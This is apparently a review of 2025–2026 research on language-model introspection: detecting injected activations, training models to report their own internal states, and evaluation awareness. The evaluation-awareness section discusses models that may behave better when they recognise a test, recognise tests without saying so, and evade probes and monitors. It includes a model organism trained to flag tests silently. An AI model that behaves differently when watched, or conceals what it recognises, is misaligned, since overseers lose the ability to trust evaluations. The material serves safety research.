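| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 per cent (27.2–71.6) | 62.8 per cent (13.3–96.7) |
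| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 per cent (39.0–84.2) | 87.8 per cent (50.0–100) |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. All three models did much better, but their accuracy without an injection was uneven. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" for only 4 of 30 prompts without an injection. It still named the right position in 35.7 per cent of injected trials with those labels, so it had some information about the location.

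The averages apply to favourable concepts. Zou and colleagues searched the vocabulary for concepts that each model located well, kept the best 300, and used 100 of them for the final test. They also chose the best layer and injection strength for each model. The best layer was at or near the first, and the added vector was three to six times as large as the original activations.

An injection this early in the network might have much the same effect as changing a word. To test this, the researchers injected nothing and instead replaced one of the ten words with the concept word or a random word. The models identified the replaced word only 0.9 to 11.1 per cent of the time, so noticing an out-of-place word does not explain their success with injections.

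They also injected random directions of the same size. The models found the right position in 0.8, 6.7 and 0 per cent of these trials, and they reported a change no more often than in uninjected trials, allowing for chance variation. This is evidence against the simplest threshold rule, since a random vector increases the size of the activations about as much as a concept vector does. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had selected the concepts for being easy to locate and had not selected the random directions.

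### Gate heads and router heads

An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and each move information from some positions to others. Zou and colleagues looked for heads that move information about an injection to the position where the model answers.

The researchers first searched the middle layers for sets of 32 heads that control whether the model reports any change. These *gate heads* make up about 3 to 4 per cent of each model's heads. The researchers then used a form of activation patching to replace the gate heads' outputs with those they would have produced without an injection. The models answered "none" much more often, although the injection was still present.

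| Share of "none" answers after an injection | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | 37.7 per cent | 25.3 per cent | 23.8 per cent |
| Gate heads patched from an uninjected run | 81.5 per cent | 60.7 per cent | 80.7 per cent |
| Same, with router heads patched from an injected run | 76.3 per cent | 53.9 per cent | 73.7 per cent |

Conversely, inserting gate-head outputs from an injected run into uninjected runs raised the share of answers that named a position from 10.6 to 41.8 per cent in Qwen, from 37.2 to 69.3 in Llama and from 12.2 to 62.6 in Gemma. The researchers had chosen the heads for these effects, but they measured the effects on new concepts and words. In earlier validation tests, random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

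In a later layer of each model, one or two *router heads* help select the position that the model reports. After an injection, these heads attend more to the token just after the affected word. When the researchers forced the heads to attend to a different position, Qwen named that position in 63 per cent of trials, Llama in 70 per cent and Gemma in 36 per cent. Gemma still named the true position in 28 per cent of trials, so it probably gets some of its information from outside these heads.

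The table's last row shows that information about the position is not enough to produce a report. Most answers were still "none" when the router heads had outputs from an injected run but the gate heads were in their uninjected state.

The researchers separated the two roles further by patching an uninjected run with gate-head outputs from an injection at one position, say 2, and router-head outputs from an injection at another, say 7. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. The gate heads mainly influence whether the model names a position, and the router heads influence which one it names, though patching the router heads also changes how often the model reports anything.

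The gate heads may also explain why some concepts are easier to locate. A head's response depends on the size of the change in the activations and on how closely that change aligns with the direction the head responds to. The leading component of the change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for easily located concepts as for difficult ones, but the head's sensitivity to it was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not alter the alignment directly to test whether it determines which concepts the models report.

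Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. The two results are compatible. Macar and colleagues' injection continued until the model answered, so attention may not have had to move the signal. In the ten-word task, the injection affected one earlier position, and the model needed attention to bring that information forward. Zou and colleagues also changed 32 heads together, which can reveal an effect spread too widely to show up in any one head.

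### Whether detecting a change counts as introspection

Zou and colleagues see anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it. In their view, a model that detects a change in its own activations already has introspective access if its report depends on that change, does not rely on earlier output, and is not a direct translation of the change into an answer. They argue that their models meet the last condition because the gate heads can block a report even when the router heads have the position.

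This is a good reply to the complaint that the models merely noticed an anomaly, because the anomaly was in the activations and the models could not have found it in the text. But it does not fully answer Singh and colleagues. A detector that determines whether the model reports a change and a pointer that selects the position would produce the same results, and neither would have to represent the change as one in the model's own state. Zou and colleagues describe their evidence for the fourth criterion as indirect.

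The disagreement also affects the grounding criterion, because whether a report is grounded depends on what it claims. In Llama 3.1 70B, the report "My state is unusual" is grounded, since injections change the answer, but "Somebody altered my activations" is not well grounded, because the model says this when only the prompt has changed.

| Models | Accuracy | Grounding | Internality | Metacognitive representation |
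|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Met on about a fifth of injections | Met for the presence and name of the concept | Met in successful trials | Indirect evidence |
| Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B | Met more often for detection than for the concept | Best supported for detection, at certain layers | Met for early detection reports | Not shown |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B | Met for some injections, but not for their source | Met for an unusual state, not for an injection as such | Met for detection | Not shown |
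| Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B | Met for many positions, with selected concepts | Met for the position | Met | Indirect evidence |

Opus 4 and 4.1 have the strongest claim to meeting the first three criteria together, because they often named the injected concept as well as detecting the injection. But the content-agnostic explanation could apply to them too. The injections continued throughout the reply, so the models may have detected an anomaly first and then named whatever word the injection made them more likely to write. Stopping the injection before the reply, as Lederman and Mahowald did with Qwen, would show how much the Opus models' success in naming concepts depends on this effect.

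## Recognising a test without saying so

In the injection experiments, researchers asked a model what it had noticed. A model may also pick up information that nobody asks about, such as signs that a conversation is a test. Needham and colleagues introduced the term *evaluation awareness* in 2025 for a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it treats real users.

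In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised an interaction as a test 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent. But it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11.0 per cent. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

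These figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. AISI worked on an early version for three days and wrote its own summary for the card. AISI later confirmed that its findings appeared representative of the final model.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.4 per cent | 11.0 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
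| Called a single interaction a test when asked | 15 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 45.5 per cent |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62 per cent | 72 per cent | 80 per cent |

### Three ways to measure recognition

Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, ask it afterwards whether it was being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its activations. Unprompted mentions are token-level evidence, and activations are mechanism-level evidence. A later answer is harder to classify, because the question may have introduced the idea of a test.

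*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested four earlier models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The tested model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls. An AI judge then searches the transcripts for remarks about testing, and people review what it flags. The judge counts even a passing remark that the situation might be a test, although models often go on to treat the situation as real.

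The testers question a model afterwards by loading a finished transcript into its context and asking whether it came from an evaluation. Or they show the model two transcripts in random order, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test. The real transcripts come from AISI staff using the coding assistant Claude Code in their work.

The rate of spontaneous mentions depends heavily on the set-up. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 26.5 per cent of cases in this study, or 36.3 per cent with its reasoning switched off, but in only 11.4 per cent in the later comparison with Opus 4.6. The rate also depends on the counting method. The model that plays the user can go back and restart part of a conversation, and it often does so after the tested model has mentioned a test, so a count that covers only the last version of each conversation misses those mentions. The fall from 11.0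 to 2.3 per cent is more reliable than a comparison across studies because both figures come from the same round of testing.

A rate of zero may just mean that the testers could not see the relevant text. Souly and colleagues found no mentions by GPT-5, but they had no access to its chain of thought.

### What a later answer shows

The rise from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent may be partly due to the models answering "evaluation" more readily for any transcript. AISI's summary does not rule this out, because it omits how often they gave that answer for real transcripts. The paired comparison avoids this problem because exactly one of the two transcripts is a test. Accuracy on that comparison rose less, from 72 to 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

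In the earlier case study, the test transcript in each pair came from the model judging it, but the real one always came from Sonnet 4.5. So Opus 4.5 may sometimes have recognised its own style of work instead of the test.

A model can also suspect a test because of the task, even if the simulation is convincing. When Souly and colleagues ran everyday coding tasks through their simulation, the best model distinguished the results from real use only 62 per cent of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to identify, and models often based their verdict on the high stakes. A model that reasons this way might also suspect a test when a real company gives it a high-stakes task.

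*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Asking a model whether it was being tested changes its input, so it may suspect a test for the first time when it rereads the transcript. AISI's comparison therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 had silently identified tests at the time, though it makes it unlikely that the model mentioned them less because it had become worse at identifying them.

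### A probe and a judge

Researchers can read a model's activations instead of asking it whether it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families.

They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task in different contexts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". As with Martorell and Bianchi's probe for happiness, the direction is the average difference between the two sets of activations, here taken at the last token of each prompt. A low score means that a prompt is towards the evaluator end.

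The new prompts were 100 real messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection and 100 questions from MASK, a test of honesty. The researchers measured the probe's success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). This is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen MASK question as more test-like than a randomly chosen WildChat message. The prompts form 10,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.7 means that the probe orders 7,000 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

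The best layer in every model had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Many other layers scored lower, and several, especially in the Olmo models, fell below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank the real messages as more test-like.

To measure mentions, the researchers collected 3,000 outputs from each model in response to 1,000 MASK prompts. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, gave each output a score:

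- 0 for no sign that the model recognised a test;
- 1 for a weak or ambiguous sign;
- 2 for explicit recognition;
- 3 if the model changed its answer because of the test.

At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs scored 0, and nearly all the others scored 1. Some of the remarks that scored above 0 may not be about a test of the model. MASK often gives the model a role to play, and in one case a recruiter in the story repeated a question. The model remarked that the user "might be testing consistency", which could also refer to the recruiter.

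The researchers had instructed the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, so they also ran a version with a scale from 0 to 100 and no such instruction. This version scored 57 to 67 per cent of the outputs from post-trained Olmo models above zero. They then read 80 Qwen and Olmo outputs that had scored 0 on the original scale and at least 75 on the new one. Only four explicitly referred to an evaluation. Most of the others discussed how to play the assigned role, so the original, stricter judge was closer to what the researchers wanted to measure.

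### Why the probe did not predict mentions

If the probe detects recognition and recognition leads to mentions, the MASK prompts with the most test-like scores should produce the most mentions. Heidari and colleagues checked this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Its absolute value stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

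That number looks smaller than it is, because so many of the judge's scores are zero. If a share q of the outputs scores above zero, even a probe that ranked all of them first would reach a correlation of only about

√(3 · q · (1 − q))

For Qwen3-32B, q is 5.27 per cent and the limit is about 0.39. The probe's correlation, 0.188, is nearly half that limit. For the Nemotron model, q is 0.17 per cent and the limit is 0.07, so we can learn almost nothing about the probe from a low correlation there.

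In four of the six models, the probe did worse than the best random direction. In Qwen3-32B it did better, but the highest correlation for a random direction was 0.134, not far below the probe's. The researchers found equally weak correlations when they read the activations at the end of the reply instead of the end of the prompt.

This is consistent with the AUROC, which measures how well the probe separates MASK questions from real messages. The correlation concerns differences among MASK questions, all of which are tests. A model could recognise them all equally well and mention a test only when something else in the prompt led it to.

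### How steering can still work

Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models along the probe direction. Pushing the activations towards the evaluator end raised the average judge score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, from starting averages below 0.1. Effects in Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty replies. Pushing them the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero.

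Steering can change what a model says even when probe scores don't predict it, because steering can push the scores far outside their usual range. Suppose the probe scores of MASK prompts all lie between −1 and 1, and a model mentions a test whenever the score falls below −5. The scores then don't predict the few mentions that occur, which have other causes. But subtracting 7 from every score would make the model mention a test every time. At full strength, the steering vector was as long as the average activation, which is probably much larger than the natural difference between two MASK prompts.

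The direction may also represent evaluation as a topic without representing that the model is being evaluated. It comes from prompts that differ in phrases such as "AI evaluator", so adding it may make the model more likely to write about evaluators, just as Lindsey's imaginary model writes "love" when a researcher stimulates that concept. The researchers describe random-direction controls for the AUROC and the correlation but none for steering, so a general disturbance to the model could account for part of the effect. The experiment shows that the direction can produce mentions, but not that it produced the few that occurred without steering.

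The Olmo developers publish their models at successive stages of training, so the researchers could see when the signals appear. The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt before post-training, and supervised fine-tuning improved the separation. At the same stage, the share of outputs with a score above zero rose from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent in the smaller model and from 0.9 to 3.4 per cent in the larger one. Both measures rose at this stage, even though one hardly predicts the other on individual prompts.

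### A model that marks tests with a symbol

To check whether a probe detects test recognition, a researcher needs to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. The source of a prompt is not enough to determine this, because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and some ChatGPT users set their own tests.

Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognised a test and not to mention tests in its reasoning. This is a *model organism*, a model that researchers have deliberately given a property they want to study.

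The next table shows how often the symbol appeared with a system prompt designed to bring out this behaviour, and how the rate changed when the prompt also described the situation.

| Prompts | No description | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 63.2 per cent | 83.3 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
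| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 per cent | 94.3 per cent | 0.0 per cent |
| WildChat (real messages) | 14.8 per cent | 62.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

The description changed the rates while the questions stayed the same, so the symbol does not depend only on the question's format. But format matters a great deal when the prompt contains no description. The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test question (rank correlation of 0.42), but not where that model had suspected that someone was deliberately evaluating it (−0.09).

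In tests where the model acts through tools, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3 per cent of cases, even when the prompt identified the task as an evaluation. Developers use these tests to look for sabotage and blackmail, so the symbol is least useful where silent recognition would matter most. Even after the training, the model still remarked on test questions in 17 per cent of its MMLU reasoning, down from 34.5 per cent.

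The researchers used the symbol to test three kinds of method: ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the output of the Jacobian Lens, and *Activation Oracles*. The Jacobian Lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model write. An Activation Oracle is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. Researchers insert an activation into the copy's first layer and ask about it. Here the researchers asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared how strongly the oracle favoured each answer.

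They developed all the methods on the original model, in which the symbol had no special meaning, then applied them to activations from before the trained model wrote the symbol. The table gives AUROCs for activations taken just before the reasoning began. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a prompt that led to the symbol above one that did not. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are collections for studying evaluation awareness.

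| Method | WildChat | BIG-Bench Hard | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from contrasting prompts | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Best probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best Jacobian Lens score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best Activation Oracle question | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

None of the methods worked on all four collections, and even the high scores may overstate how well the methods work. Every BIG-Bench Hard prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a method can score well there by detecting how the prompt starts. The scores in the last three rows of the table are also inflated because they come from the best of many versions. When the researchers switched off the oracle's special training and again chose the best of 18 versions, the median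 was still 0.58, so the training had added little.

The contrast probe in the top row and the probe used by Heidari and colleagues both follow earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Outside BIG-Bench Hard, the contrast probe did no better than chance. But steering along its direction raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2 per cent. As before, a direction could change what a model wrote without predicting what it would write unsteered.

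Despite these failures, the methods may still be able to detect recognition. The symbol may mainly mean "this looks like an exam question", and training may have linked such questions to it through a mechanism that the original model lacks. A method that detected another form of recognition would then score badly. The model might also recognise a test only later, as it reasons, although readings from the reasoning were not generally better. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one such model, and that its recognition is not entirely hidden because the symbol expresses it.

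### What developers report

System cards mostly report how often a model spontaneously mentions that it is being tested. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) give such rates, typically based on an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a drop from one release to the next could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests or mentions fewer of those it recognises.

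Different testers can also form opposite impressions of the same model. AISI found that Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested, but Apollo Research, another outside organisation, reported "high levels" of such mentions in early versions. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

Anthropic supplemented these counts with an Activation Oracle that writes open-ended descriptions instead of answering a set question. In one example, the oracle received the activation at the end of a line of verse about someone grabbing a carrot. It described a children's rhyme that was probably about a rabbit, although the line didn't mention one.

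To estimate silent recognition, Anthropic used a contrived scenario about blackmail. The oracle described the activations at 50 random tokens of each reply. If any of the 50 descriptions mentioned awareness of a test, the reply counted as showing silent recognition. The rates were very high, and the counted replies often included ones that never mentioned a test.

This rule makes false alarms likely. Suppose the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2 per cent of tokens, independently of one another. It would then flag

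1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

of replies by mistake. Anthropic compared steered and unsteered runs of the same scenario, which does not show how often the oracle would flag an ordinary conversation. The scenario is also so contrived that the oracle might infer a test from its content, whether or not Opus 4.6 had done so.

Steering gives better evidence that the model uses some information of this kind. Anthropic computed a direction from two descriptions of the assistant, as an AI being tested and as an AI having a conversation. When it suppressed this direction during simulated conversations, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often and cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Random control directions and three others related to evaluation or fiction had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail and sabotage, however, harmful behaviour stayed near zero even when the model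 mentioned tests far less often.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in cooperation. The model may behave better because it thinks it is in a test, in which case the tests underestimate how often it would help with misuse in practice. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which would protect real users too.

### Silent recognition or prompt style

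The mismatch in the open models may mean that they recognise tests but rarely mention it. Or the probe may be responding to how test prompts are written, in which case the models may not be recognising tests.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test questions differ from real messages in topic, style and length. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe's direction, because the paired prompts used to derive it match in these respects. But the matching applies only to those pairs. Other prompts could still score low because they contain formal instructions or an assigned role, even if the model does not represent them as tests.

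Some of their own results suggest the same. When they averaged the Nemotron model's scores over every token of the prompt, the AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3. The probe distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but it placed the real messages nearer the evaluator end. It had ranked other benchmarks in the correct order, so the researchers conclude that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark. That would be odd if the direction represented recognition of a test.

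However, a model could use the style of a prompt as evidence of a test, much as a student recognises an exam paper partly by its layout. As in the cue experiments, the activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers could separate style from recognition by rewriting real requests in the style of a benchmark and benchmark questions in the style of real requests, while also varying what the model has reason to believe about the situation. A probe for recognition should follow the belief and not the style, and undoing the change it detects should also undo any effect of the belief on behaviour.

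The probe did not reliably predict spontaneous mentions or the symbol, so on present evidence, style explains the open-model results at least as well as silent recognition. The case for silent recognition is stronger for Opus 4.6. It can often identify tests when asked, it seldom mentions them, and suppressing a direction related to testing changes some of its behaviour. But these findings come from different experiments, and none shows that the model recognised a test in a particular conversation without mentioning it.

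## Models trained to report their own computation

Researchers could not determine what Claude Opus 4.6 had silently recognised, partly because they had no independent record to compare with its answers. Ordinary training doesn't make such a comparison either. A model learns to predict text and then to give replies that people or other programs rate highly. Neither process checks a statement such as "I carried the one" against the activations that produced the sum, so a false self-description that sounds right does as well in training as a true one.

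The software that runs a model can log some of the model's internal states, which provides correct answers to questions about those states. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) used such logs to train open models to answer questions about their own computation.

### Which expert processed "cat"?

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. Most of their layers have a set of smaller networks, called experts, instead of a single multi-layer perceptron. For each token, a *router* scores all the experts in the layer, and only the few highest-scoring experts process the token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of the 40 layers has 256 experts, eight of which are active for any one token.

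A typical question is which expert the router at layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. Anyone who runs the model can look up the answer, and a random guess among 256 experts is right about 0.4 per cent of the time. Geiping's main results come from a smaller model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts per layer, so a random guess is right 3.1 per cent of the time. As with questions about sampling temperature, a model can't answer by imitating how people describe themselves.

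Geiping compares this ability to *proprioception*, the sense that tells people where their arms are when their eyes are shut. An arm has a position whether or not its owner senses it, and other people can check. He counts a trained report as proprioception if it meets three conditions:

1. The state exists independently of the report, the report does not change it, and an observer with full access to the model's computations can verify it.
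2. The state is internal, so nobody can observe it directly in the text, though someone might infer it with enough computation.
3. Natural changes in the state change the report, even when the visible text stays the same.

The last condition resembles Lindsey's grounding criterion. None of the conditions corresponds to his metacognitive criterion, because Geiping does not specify how the state must lead to the report.

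### Labels that keep up with the model

Training changes a model's weights, so the model may send "cat" to a different expert than before. A label recorded before training can therefore describe a choice that the model no longer makes. Geiping argues that training on such labels teaches the wrong skill. The model can't find the old choice in its current activations, so it can improve only by guessing from the text.

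He therefore took every label from the same forward pass that the model was learning from. In the first stage, the model completed fixed answers to fixed questions. In the second, it replied to an ordinary request, then answered, in its own words, a question about a token from an earlier turn. Training in this second stage corrected only the value it reported, such as an expert number or a word.

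He also kept a lookup table of the most common answer for each combination of token, layer and question. When the correct answer matched the table, the example counted only a tenth as much, so the model gained little from memorising which expert usually handles a token such as "cat".

The correct answers to most kinds of question did shift during training. Where they had shifted, the trained model mostly gave the current answer.

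### Accuracy on twelve questions

Four of the twelve questions concern routing and four concern the model's prediction of the next token. One of these asks for the prediction's *entropy*, which measures how uncertain it is:

entropy = −(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + p₂ · log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely and 3 bits if eight are.

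The remaining four use the *logit lens*, a simpler method related to the Jacobian Lens that applies the model's last step directly to activations from an earlier layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after both stages of training, with a separate model for each group of four.

| Question | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model where the table was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
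| Top expert | 3.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 | 44.7 |
| Expert at a given rank | 3.1 | 8.6 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Nearest word with the same top expert | <0.01 | 19.8 | 35.7 | 24.6 |
| Next token at a given rank | <0.01 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 34.6 |
| Likeliest token that did not follow | <0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Probability of the token that followed | 1.0 | 26.3 | 36.1 | 25.2 |
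| Entropy | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Lens: token at a given rank | <0.01 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| Lens: probability of the token that followed | 1.0 | 76.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Lens: entropy | 5.6 | 18.8 | 24.5 | 13.7 |
| Layer at which the top prediction settled | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 | 34.0 |

A model trained on the top-expert question alone did better still, at 70.5 per cent. The last column can't cover every question that the table got wrong. If the model scored 44.7 per cent on all of those and answered the other 19 per cent perfectly, its top-expert total would be only 55.2 per cent, not 62.8. The column may leave out questions for which the table had no entry.

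Geiping answers "mostly yes" to whether models can learn proprioception. The results support that answer for questions about the top expert, the most likely alternative token and entropy, but barely for those about the logit lens. The table's highest score, 78.1 per cent, is among the least impressive, because giving the same answer every time would score 76.1 per cent. The model never applies the logit lens in normal use, so to answer the lens questions it would have to carry out an investigator's calculation as well as report the result.

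The routing skill carried over to new situations. The model could answer about its own text as well as the user's, including a word in its previous answer to a routing question, and about words further back in the conversation than in training. Models from the Qwen, GLM and OLMoE families also learned the task, but they differed widely in how well they reported routing for their own earlier replies.

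### The same text with different routing

Computers round their calculations, and the rounding depends partly on how many requests a server processes together. When two experts have almost equal scores, the same text can therefore produce a different top expert from one run to the next. These rare cases test the third condition directly. The trained model still named one of the two experts, but when the top expert changed between runs, it identified the correct one no more often than chance.

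This is a hard test. LFM2.5 uses four experts to process each token, so two experts that tie for first place are both used, with nearly equal weight, whichever ranks first. Swapping their order leaves almost no trace for the model to detect later. Still, these results give no evidence that the model meets the third condition for changes this small.

Geiping also forced larger changes in the routing. The models that had completed both stages of training reported the altered routing better than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. That is the only case in which the router's input doesn't help predict the answer, so the failure could mean that the models infer the router's choice from its input instead of detecting the choice directly. But forced routing can also damage the computation that the model needs for its answer, which could also explain the failure.

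### Effects on the rest of the model

Some models scored lower on capability tests after the training, although according to the paper's abstract it does not affect capabilities. After LFM2.5 had learned all twelve questions, its score fell from 87.8 to 79.8 per cent on one mathematics test and by about one point on an easier one. The version trained on lens questions answered 39.0 per cent of trivia questions correctly, down from 68.5. Qwen3.6 lost nearly 30 points on the easier mathematics test after the first stage of training on next-token questions. Geiping attributes the losses in the other model families to training settings that he had not tuned enough.

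The most consistent change in behaviour was that the trained models claimed fewer human attributes, such as being able to scratch somebody's head. He had also wondered whether learning to report its states would make a model easier for outsiders to interpret, but probes were about as accurate after training as before.

### Interpretability results as labels

Instead of logged values, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability experiments as labels. They trained an *explainer* model to answer three kinds of question about a *target* model:

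- what sort of text activates a given direction (a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names);
- how the target's output would change if a researcher patched a given activation;
- how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A".

The target stayed fixed throughout. When a model "explained itself", a copy altered by training was describing the original.

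| Target and task | Same model as explainer | Different model as explainer | Same model without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, describing directions (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, effect of patching (per cent exactly right) | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, effect of removing the hint (per cent exactly right) | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

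Self-explanation also required less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training directions, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score on the first task, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Li and colleagues see these results as evidence of privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the target, scored 77.0 on the first task, so it explained Llama 3.1 as well as Llama 3.1 did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a conversion between the two models' activations. They conclude that similar activations help, a complication that also arose when models predicted their own behaviour. In the first two tasks, the researchers inserted the activation into the explainer's input as if it were a word, so the explainer had to interpret an activation it was given and did not have to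 find anything in its own computation.

The hint task needs no inserted activation, and it comes closest to asking a model why it gave its answer. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. The trained model could succeed by simulating how it would answer without the hint and comparing that with its actual answer. If Llama used this method to predict Qwen's behaviour, it would be simulating itself rather than Qwen.

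### Explanations that follow current behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, extended the hint task to a model whose behaviour changes during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour and penalised it for departing from that behaviour, but it still drifted a little. When the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals, even though none of its training labels came from its current behaviour. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and described its original behaviour more often than its current behaviour.

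Stale labels apparently do less harm here than Geiping feared. In an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, the effect appeared when at least about 70 per cent of the labels matched what the model was currently doing. That threshold can't be universal, because Qwen also learned to describe itself from labels made for Llama, only 53 per cent of which matched Qwen's own. Its accuracy about itself was then 69 per cent, down from 88 per cent with its own labels. Perhaps "say what I would answer" is an easier rule to learn than a list of another model's habits, but routing may offer no rule that simple.

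Guo and colleagues tested whether answers and explanations share a computation by copying activations between questions that had the same hint but different outcomes. They measured how far each copy moved the model's answer and how far it moved the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty.

This makes it less likely that the explanation comes from a separate stored record. But the model answered and explained in different runs, so the shared computation could again be self-simulation.

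### Training models to detect injections

Untrained models detect some injected concepts, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa found in *Steering Awareness* (2025) that training makes them far more reliable. They trained seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent before training, and naming the concept in 71.2 per cent. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 per cent and named the concept in 29.1 per cent. None of the seven reported an injection in the main control trials.

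The concepts were new, but the researchers had made their vectors in the same way as the training ones. They also tried other ways of making vectors on Gemma 2 9B. When the resulting vectors pointed in much the same direction as the usual ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), Gemma detected 64 to 96 per cent of them, compared with at most 9 per cent when the similarity was below 0.3, so it had learned to recognise a family of directions. Random vectors of the same size counted as "no injection", and Gemma denied 94 per cent of them. Such a denial is correct if the question is whether a concept was injected, but false if the question is whether anyone altered the activations.

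In Gemma, the effects of injecting different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction in the later layers. The researchers used a simple linear formula to predict the final effect from the injected vector. Adding this predicted effect at the last layer gave almost the same probability of a detection report as a full injection (0.503 against 0.502). The result fits Singh and colleagues' caution that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity.

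Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. After training, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded more often in all five models tested, and in Gemma the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. Gemma's score on a mathematics test also fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, though slightly weakening the trained changes recovered some of the loss.

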